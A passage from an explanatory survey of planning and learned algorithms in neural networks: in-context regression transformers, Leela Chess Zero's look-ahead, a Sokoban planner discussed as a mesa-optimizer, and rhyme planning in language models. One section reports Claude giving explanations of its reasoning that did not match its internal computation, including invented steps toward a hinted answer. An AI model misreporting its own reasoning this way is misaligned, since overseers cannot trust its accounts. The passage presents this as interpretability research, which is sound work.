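The untrained region is smaller than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given direction. In three dimensions only 75% do, yet the threshold was still near 120°, so the share of tasks covered in training can't be the whole explanation.

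The number of tasks also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, drawn from regions of different sizes. With too few tasks, the models failed on new tasks even inside the training region. With many tasks from a narrow region, they handled new tasks inside it but not outside. They generalized everywhere only when the tasks were numerous and varied.

Given only a few examples, specialized models predicted more accurately inside their training region than ordinary least squares, which finds the slopes with the lowest squared error and uses no knowledge of which tasks are likely. Similarly, someone who assumes that every slope lies between 1 and 2 can make a good guess from one noisy example if the assumption is true, but the same assumption leads to errors when the slope is 3.

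Goddard and colleagues also compared the transformers with the best possible predictor for the training tasks. For a task outside the training region, that predictor can at best choose the nearest task inside it. Transformers trained on angles of 45° or more did better on distant tasks, which was possible only because they had not fully learned to exclude tasks that never occurred in training.

### Robustness and failure when the prompts change

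Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, proved that a large enough transformer, trained on enough data, can remain accurate when the mix of tasks changes. Their main bound, in simplified notation, is

error on the new tasks ≤ 4R √((χ² + 1) E) + 2B

Here the error is the part that remains after subtracting unavoidable noise. The other terms are as follows:

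- R is the largest size that the average y for any input can have.
- E is how much worse the transformer does on the training mix than the best possible predictor for that mix.
- B is the error of that best predictor on the new tasks, which falls as the prompt includes more examples.
- χ² measures how far the new mix of tasks departs from the training mix.

If one kind of task makes up 10% of training and all of the test, χ² is 9, and the first term is √10 (about 3.2) times as large as it would be if the test had the same mix of tasks as training. A larger network and more training data can offset this by reducing E. But if the test includes a kind of task that never occurred in training, χ² is infinite, and no amount of data makes the bound useful.

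The proof that a transformer can make E small assumes that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs, so it doesn't cover a prompt whose inputs have variance 4 after training on variance 1. The theorem is consistent with the step-size example because it deals with changes in how often familiar kinds of task appear, and the example changes the inputs within each task. The proof also concerns a network with the lowest possible error on its training data, and doesn't show that gradient descent will find it.

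A network can succeed even when the bound is infinite. Above 120°, the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained solved tasks that had no chance of appearing in training. The researchers also describe earlier studies in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed, or when new tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. They suggest that training on more varied inputs might prevent some of these failures. When they tested this, performance on shifted inputs improved with variety, though the results were noisy.

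Engineers can also repair some failures without retraining the network. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, adjusted the attention temperature, a number τ that divides the scores before softmax. They analysed a single layer with an approximate form of softmax, and showed that its error on changed prompts has the form

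error = a/τ² − b/τ + c

where a, b and c depend on the network's weights and on the new distribution. If a and b are positive, the error is lowest at τ = 2a/b.

The step-size example shows why this helps. Suppose the temperature τ divides the total that the linear attention layer adds to its prediction. At variance 4, one step then multiplies the error in the slope by 1 − 3.6/τ. Squaring this factor gives a = 12.96, b = 7.2 and c = 1, so the best temperature is 3.6, which removes the error. At the original temperature of 1, the step makes the squared error 6.76 times as large.

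A single temperature can't correct for every change in the inputs. If the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 4 in another, a temperature of 2.25 multiplies the error at each step by 0.6 in the first direction and −0.6 in the second. The error shrinks in both directions, but much more slowly than on the training inputs, where the factor is 0.1. Any other temperature makes one of the two factors larger in magnitude.

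Demir and Doğan confirmed their formula in simulations. They also report that adjusting the temperature improved the answers of two language models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, when some of the examples in the prompt were noisy. In the regression setting, the formula for the best temperature uses the averages and variances of the new inputs and tasks, so whoever sets the temperature has to know or estimate how the prompts have changed.

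## Planning inside networks that play chess and Sokoban

Networks that play games are a more natural place to look for planning than the transformers that fit a regression inside the prompt. A good move often depends on what can happen several moves later, whereas those transformers refine one estimate and have no moves to plan. Researchers have closely examined one network that plays chess and another that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Nobody programmed either network to look ahead, but both represent future moves, and those representations affect the next move.

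### Probes, ablation and activation patching

To test whether the delivery network plans a route before the van leaves the depot, researchers could train a probe to read the third street of the route from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. The probe, rather than the network, might also be working out the street from the address. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

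Ablation tests whether the network uses a part, but it can also disrupt other things the part does. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the network on two nearly identical inputs, then copy some activations from one run into the other. For example, suppose the delivery network gets the same request twice, once with a bridge open and once with it closed, and chooses a different first turn each time. The researchers repeat the open-bridge run but insert the closed-bridge activations at one point in the network. If the first turn changes, the network was using information about the bridge at that point. Patching leaves intact whatever the two runs have in common, such as the address. Researchers can follow the information through the network by patching many points in turn.

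In chess, they usually measure the effect on the log odds of the correct move. For a probability p,

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A reduction of 1.5 takes a move from a probability of 50% to 18%.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose programmed tree search relies on a trained network, as KataGo's does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search, so the network had to choose a move in one forward pass through 15 layers. A bot that uses a slightly smaller version, also without search, is rated above 2600 on the site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs. Leela's network learned partly by imitating the results of tree searches that used an earlier version of it.

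The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine its activations one square at a time. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. The paper counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should help it choose the knight move.

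Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line of play. They kept a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

1. A much smaller chess network gave each of the winning player's moves a probability of at most 10%, which suggests that simple rules would miss them.
2. Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
3. The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line of play was predictable.

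For each of the roughly 22,500 puzzles that passed, the researchers made an altered board by adding or removing a pawn or moving one piece. They chose alterations that turned Leela away from the winning move but barely affected the smaller network, so that patching would pick out what Leela had detected and the smaller network had not.

Patching the altered square had the largest effect in early layers, as expected, because the alteration enters the network there. In late layers, patching the square where the first move lands had the largest effect, which was also expected, because the network computes its output partly from that square. In the middle layers, patching the square where the third move lands also had a large effect. At layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares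 averaged 0.55.

The researchers also found a part of the network that carries this information back to the first move. Each attention layer has several heads, which score the tokens separately. In layer 12, one head often links the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing that single score reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 scores. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as the knight. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's square, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

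A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The patching and ablation results show that the network also uses this information, so the evidence for look-ahead in these puzzles is strong.

However, a network can look ahead without searching. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. It might instead follow only one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line turns out badly.

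### How look-ahead varies with the position

The selected puzzles can't show how common look-ahead is. The first test removed positions that a weak network could handle, and the second removed positions that Leela got wrong. The experiments could have come out the same way whether Leela looks ahead in every position or only in the puzzles that passed, which make up 2.5% of an original set that was already unusually tactical. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela always looks ahead, and they note that people also judge many positions without calculating.

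The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. Only 47% of the original puzzles have this pattern. Most of the effects were much weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles, so the averages represent positions with this pattern better than chess positions in general.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In three-move puzzles where the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere, patching the head in layer 12 had a larger effect than patching any other head. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head made little difference. The layer 12 head also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate.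 In longer puzzles without checkmate, another head in the same layer was more active.

Cruz found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though a probe could decode that move only weakly. The fifth move's square had a strong effect if the opponent had captured on the landing squares of both the first and third moves, but almost none if the fifth move landed where the opponent's piece had just moved. The main head responded to the same pattern of captures whether it came in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. The network seems to reuse some of its components for different depths, but only for certain kinds of exchange.

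Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves about equal probability. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which shows that future moves from both lines can affect the choice. This is weaker evidence that Leela compares the lines, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move automatically raises the others. Two separate pattern detectors, each supporting its own move, could produce the same result. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

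### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not tell whether look-ahead ever finds a move that the network fails to play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such cases. They applied the network's final output step to each earlier layer's activations to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In some puzzles, it would have played the winning move at a middle layer, but its final output favored a different move. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

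They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. In the forgotten puzzles, the third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead of the winning one.

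In one forgotten puzzle, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%. When the researchers cut the link from the third move's square in the layer 12 head, the probability fell to 1.0%. The output probabilities therefore depended on look-ahead, although the network's chosen move did not follow it. For this link, the measure D(x) would be 0.83 if the score is the probability of the winning move, but undefined if the score is 1 for playing that move and 0 otherwise.

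The researchers suspected that late layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 92.4%, up from 88.6%, although it failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved without the shift. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general push towards attacking moves, which are often correct in puzzles, and not from letting solutions found in earlier layers reach the output.

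A preference for safe moves is probably useful in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for the version without the last layer. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so training would have rewarded that move if these positions had come up. The base objective was right, and look-ahead had often found the right move, but the network followed a habit suited to more common positions.

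### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One bad push can make a level impossible, which gives the player a reason to plan before pushing any boxes.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how one network plans its moves in Sokoban. The network trained on 900,000 levels, each a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step. It had no built-in search algorithm or model of what each move would do.

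The network is recurrent and has about 1.3 million weights, far fewer than Leela. Its three layers run three times for each step in the game, and its activations carry over from one step to the next, so it can keep working on a plan for as long as the game lasts.

The network's activations form 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the level. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right. Other channels do the same for other directions, and some record the player's own path. The plan is held in 59 of the channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across it later.

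The network builds and revises a plan as follows:

1. **Start.** Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate the squares next to them in the matching channels.
2. **Extend.** Another set of weights spreads each path to the next square. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Going straight has larger weights than turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
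3. **Stop.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which keep a path from running through them.
4. **Choose.** If a box could leave a square in two directions, the two channels inhibit each other, and the stronger one shuts off the weaker.
5. **Backtrack.** If a path runs into a wall, the negative activation spreads back along it. This weakens the path and lets an alternative grow.

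In one level, a path growing backwards from a target reached a junction where it could go up or turn. It went up, turned right at a wall and hit another wall. Negative activation then spread back to the junction, and the path took the other branch and connected with the box. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had carried over from earlier steps, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for boxes and the player made the player take a different action in 88% of attempts. Four more networks, trained separately with the same design, had similar channels and weights, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

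### The effect of extra time

An earlier paper on the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), tested whether more time improves the network's plans by showing it the opening position several times before it moved. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 gave a slightly smaller gain. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also found that up to five thinking steps helped a network of this kind solve more medium and hard levels.

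Extra thinking time helps mainly by preventing hasty pushes. On levels that the network could solve only with six thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't get that time. With more time, a probe could read a longer plan from the network's activations, and that plan predicted its later moves better.

The network also takes extra time on its own. It sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Its plans were worse at the start of these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and they improved faster while it walked. Giving it six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of these circles. When the researchers trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, waiting replaced many of the circles. Some circles are probably accidents,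 but most seem to give the network time to finish its plan.

How long the network plans before it pushes a box therefore depends on the level. The benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps. It then grew somewhat more on hard levels but eventually declined on medium ones. The researchers speculate that, on medium levels, the network learned better rules for when to stop and plan.

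### Larger levels

The middle of the network can process a grid of any size, because it applies the same weights to every square. The last part, which turns the plan into a move, accepts only the original size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with small probes that read the next move from the activations, and then tried the network on a public collection of levels:

| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
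|---|---|---|
| Within the training size | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than in training | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than in training | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels, so its planning procedure generalizes to some extent. The falling share of solved levels is harder to interpret because larger levels often need longer solutions or have more boxes. The probes also agreed with the original output only 78% of the time on medium levels, so some failures may come from the probes rather than the plan.

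A simpler test avoids some of these problems. The researchers built zig-zag levels, in which a box has to travel along one winding corridor, so the levels are long but require hardly any choices. The network solved them up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 on, however many thinking steps it had. More steps would have helped if the search had run out of time, so the network must have failed for some other reason.

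The later paper found the cause of a similar failure. The activation that represents a path fades as the path gets longer, and on a level of 40 by 40 squares the network could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each extension passed on 90% of the activation (an invented figure), 35% would remain after 10 squares, which might be enough to keep the path going, but only 4% would remain after 30. Training never penalized this fading, because paths in training levels were short.

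Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the weights that update the plan by 1.2, without retraining. The network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved the level with the misleading junction at sizes up to 40 by 40. The original network had solved that level at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30. In the invented example, the same change raises the factor per square from 0.9 to 1.08, so the path no longer fades.

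Even with the repair, the plan faded again on still larger levels, and larger multipliers could make it unstable. With a multiplier of 1.4, one plan on a 40 by 40 level went round in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. However, the paper's main text gives 1.4 as the multiplier that solved a 40 by 40 level, while its appendix gives 1.2. The procedure that extends paths needs to be strong enough to sustain a good path but weak enough to let a bad one fade, and the range of strengths that works probably depends on the size of the level.

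The transformers with a fixed step size failed in much the same way. In both cases, the learned procedure still runs, but one of its constants suits only the training range. The Sokoban failure was easier to repair because the researchers already knew which weights extend the plan. They also tried scaling all the weights, or only those of the plan channels, but neither worked as well.

Besides having trouble with unfamiliar sizes, the network sometimes chooses a different plan when the player starts one square further over or an obstacle has a slightly different shape, even though the best plan is the same. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain this. They also don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which matters in levels where boxes block each other.

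### Whether the network has an internal objective

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether the network searches. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. Its researchers could not find a value for each plan in the activations. They also found no correlation between the number of thinking steps a level needed and the amount of work a standard search program did on it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a single plan rather than comparing several.

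The 2025 paper examined the weights directly. In a level with two equally good paths, both appeared in the activations at once, and then the slightly stronger one shut off the other. When the researchers cut the weights through which the two directions inhibit each other, both paths stayed active. From this, the paper concludes that mesa-optimizers exist. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but say they found only "sort of a value function".

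A route planner keeps its routes separate from their scores, but in the Sokoban network the same activations represent a path and determine whether the network chooses it. They carry some information about the path's results, since targets strengthen them and walls weaken them, but they don't measure its length. The network usually picks the shorter path only because that path usually connects first.

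The researchers used this to make the network choose badly. They set its starting activations so that two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7, each had two squares left to reach the target. The network finished both and chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The six extra pushes reduce the score by only 0.6 points, compared with the 10 points for finishing, but choosing them shows that the network's criterion differs from the base objective. The test shows what the criterion is, but because the researchers had to plant the unfinished paths, it doesn't measure how often the criterion causes a bad choice in play.

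The 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and whether this counts as one depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The network chooses between candidate paths using a number that reflects more than the current square. But the same weights that extend the paths also determine which ones it prefers, so there is no separate scoring rule that a researcher could replace to make it prefer, say, paths with few turns. One can describe the network as searching for a path that connects a box to a target, or as following rules that extend and prune paths. Both descriptions fit the mechanism, but the first is more useful for predicting what the network will do in a new level of moderate size, while the second explains why it fails in a long corridor.

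### Answers for particular inputs

The experiments on both networks partly answer the three questions about single inputs. In the table, the chess question is about look-ahead, because nobody has shown that Leela searches, and the measure of output is whether the network finds the winning move.

| Input | Does it run? | Does the output depend on it? | Does the output score well? |
|---|---|---|---|
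| Chess, hard puzzles that Leela solves | Yes, in many | Yes, strongly in some | Yes, by selection |
| Chess, forgotten puzzles | Yes, in many | The probabilities do, but the chosen move goes against it | No |
| Chess, ordinary positions | Unknown | Unknown | Often |
| Sokoban, levels of the training size | Yes | Yes, on average | Usually |
| Sokoban, long zig-zag levels | It starts, but the path fades | Probably | No |
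| Sokoban, planted paths of unequal length | Yes | Yes | Yes by activation, less well by reward |

Most of these results are averages over a group of inputs. Cutting one link may have a large effect in one chess puzzle and almost none in another, and the network may have other routes for the same information. In some forgotten puzzles, patching had detected look-ahead and the next-to-last layer still preferred the winning move. Cutting the main link removed that preference in only 30% of these puzzles. In the rest, the preference may have come from other heads or from heuristics that happened to favour the same move.

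### The predictions about clean search

Hobbhahn and Peigné predicted that networks trained on chess or mazes would use heuristics that resemble parts of a search, rather than a clean, repeated search. Leela fits this prediction fairly well. Its look-ahead uses different heads for different patterns of captures and treats checkmates differently, and a preference for safe moves can override it. Its early layers favour simple captures, while later layers favour checks and then subtler moves. One head handles the same exchange at three different depths, which is the clearest sign of a reusable step. But researchers have explained only a small part of the network, so a cleaner search could still exist in the rest.

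The Sokoban network fits the prediction less well. Finding a path for a box is much like solving a maze, and the network does it by repeatedly applying the same small step to every square. A programmer could write the main procedure in about a page. But the weights favour some directions over others, 21 of the 96 channels have no known function, and the network's choices sometimes depend on irrelevant details.

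The two networks also differ as we would expect from the argument about loops. Leela must finish within 15 layers, each with its own weights, whereas the Sokoban network can reuse its three layers at every step. But the games differ too, so the comparison doesn't show that recurrence caused the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without recurrence on Sokoban and found a plan in its activations that affected its moves. Nobody has traced how that network builds its plan. If it relies on many special cases instead of repeating one step like the recurrent network, that would be better evidence that the number of steps and how hard loops are to implement determine whether training produces a clean search.

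## Planning in language models

The chess and Sokoban networks each trained on a single game, while language models train on many kinds of text, some of which rewards thinking ahead. The second line of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the first, so it helps to pick its last word before writing the rest. A language model could do this within a forward pass, without writing the plan down. It could also write out its options before it answers, which gets around the limit on steps in a single pass.

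A language model can reuse some work from earlier forward passes without writing it out, because attention lets each new token draw on the activations of earlier tokens. But each layer can use only the results of lower layers, and only written tokens go back in at the first layer, so reusing activations avoids repeating work without adding steps in sequence.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for part of the network, built from 30 million features (units that often stand for one recognizable concept), and traced how the features influenced each other. Because the replacement is an imperfect copy, they tested their explanations by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

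In the main example, the first line of a couplet is about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the team had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

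When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Intervening worked only at the line-break token. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons, so the plan affected the middle of the line as well as its end. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

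The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model, Haiku, may have improvised the others, or the replacement model used to study it may have lacked features for the planned words. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so failing to find a plan is weak evidence that there was none.

It is also unclear whether Haiku searched. It had at least two candidates, and the second took over when the researchers suppressed the first. But the sound of "grab it" could have activated both words, and "carrot" could have strengthened "rabbit", without a separate step that scored the two against each other. The Sokoban network had no such step.

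Haiku can also work out an answer and recall it at the same time. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which led to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento. But a direct link from Dallas to Austin also supported the original answer. They found parallel paths like these in almost every prompt they investigated. Ablating one path may therefore understate how much the model relied on it, as with a backup circuit.

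### Planning and improvising in a smaller model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested whether a model plans on some inputs and improvises on others. They studied Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion weights. They count a feature as part of a plan for a later token if it meets two criteria:

1. The feature promotes that token.
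2. Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

If a feature promotes a token but matters only just before the token appears, they call this improvisation.

Given the couplet about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria at any word, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the end, so although both models found a rhyme, apparently only Haiku planned one.

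The researchers then chose 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not label the other 36. In some of those 36, suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense, so they could not tell whether they had removed a plan or just broken the model. They found no clear rule for when the model planned. It used different methods on similar tasks, and sometimes on successive tokens of the same program.

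This is some of the most direct evidence that a language model with fixed weights plans on some inputs and not on others, but the criteria for planning may be too loose. One task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. As the model wrote the first bracket of the formula, features that promote the "2" in n + 2 were already active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different program that failed the tests. But the earliest of these features was active at the word "find" in the instructions, which seems to come before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. Because the model reads from left to right, it could not yet have known which formula it would need. The feature evidently affected the program, but it can hardly have been a plan for that formula. Nainani and colleagues also report features that met both criteria even though most of the tokens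 they promoted were unrelated to the task. Some of the 13 planning cases may therefore be false positives.

The researchers also tested the base version of the model, before instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). It solved all 11 of the improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the "2" and for a minus sign from a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, but wrote the right one when the researchers suppressed the minus sign features. They conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. The comparison is small, though, and the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

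### How planning changes with model size

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A plan has to cause a later word (forward planning) and also shape the words before it so that the later word fits (backward planning). They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly, a model has to write "an" before "accountant".

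The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed, but they already had features for words like "accountant" that made "an" more likely. When the researchers multiplied the activity of these features by five, the models did much better. In a similar test, models below 14 billion weights could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

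The same models planned less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and the larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new wording of the second line did not make that rhyme any easier to reach than the original wording did. These models usually begin the second line with little planning and look back for the required sound near its end. Hanna and Ameisen describe the models' abilities as "piecemeal", with separate mechanisms for separate tasks. Hobbhahn and Peigné similarly predicted that a general-purpose model would use different circuits for chess and Go.

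Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found that planning is much more widespread. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. At the end of the first line, they shifted the activations from one rhyme towards another, and most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had normally produced the original one. They also removed the last word from finished second lines and asked the model to supply it again without seeing the first line. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had been written to lead up to it. The effects were generally stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning.

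The two studies disagree partly because they test for rhyme planning in different ways, and partly because they define planning differently. The activations at the last word of the first line also record how that word sounds. A model that chose no word in advance, but checked this sound before writing each new word, would respond to the same changes to those activations. Maar and colleagues would still call this planning because the sound influences the words leading up to the rhyme, but it is a weaker kind than choosing "rabbit" before the line begins.

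In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights for a plan at the line break, where Haiku had one. Probes could read the coming rhyme there, and did so more accurately in the largest models of each family. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, depending on the layer. The other models hardly ever switched, because they took the rhyme from the rhyming word itself. Probes alone would have suggested a plan at the line break in the largest model of every family, although only Gemma-3-27B was using one.

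Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama model with 70 billion weights did not use the line break and the much smaller Gemma model did. Maar and colleagues likewise found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. However, Ma and Rui's rate for Gemma comes from five pairs of prompts and varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

The plans in all these studies are short, typically a rhyme, an article or part of a formula. The studies don't establish whether a planning mechanism keeps working on text unlike the training data. A larger model might plan on more kinds of input even if each mechanism fails outside a narrow range of inputs.

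### Whether written reasoning reflects the search

A model's written reasoning can look like a record of a search, but the answer may have come from somewhere else.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Internally, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to the hinted answer. Other explanations were accurate. For the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step Claude had described.

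In the case with the hint, Claude wrote out a calculation, but the hint had already determined the result. Researchers can test whether written steps affect the answer by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes, much as they would ablate part of a network. Tracing the internal process is harder. Anthropic's tools capture only a fraction of the computation, and in 2025 researchers needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, while modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning.

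### Puzzles that become too long

Puzzles avoid some of these difficulties, because a program can check every move. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave language models four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
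- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. An actor may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Researchers compared reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, with similar models that do not. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero, even when the ordinary models got extra attempts so that both kinds used the same number of tokens.

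The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got larger, but began to write less near the size at which they failed completely, even though they were mostly well below their token limits. This decline was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weakest in Claude.

The researchers also checked the solutions Claude tried in its written reasoning. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found a correct one later. On the hardest puzzles, it found none and often stayed with an early mistake. So Claude's text shows it trying and replacing candidate solutions, at least on medium puzzles.

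### Why the models failed

The models may have stopped searching or made mistakes while searching, or the test may have been unfair. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the test was unfair because it didn't separate reasoning from the ability to write out a long answer, some puzzles had no solution, and the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. According to the paper's acknowledgments, the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing.

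The output limit can explain only some of the failures. Most of the models could write up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens (an assumed figure), listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and listing them for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. But the models began to fail at around 8 disks, whose 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. A model might also write less on large puzzles because it has learned that a full answer would be too long. That would help explain the shorter reasoning, and the *Comment* suggests that models have some awareness of their limits.

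Small mistakes can also look like a sudden collapse. A solution counts as correct only if every move is legal and the last one completes the puzzle. If each move is right with a fixed probability, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution falls quickly as disks are added:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
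| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

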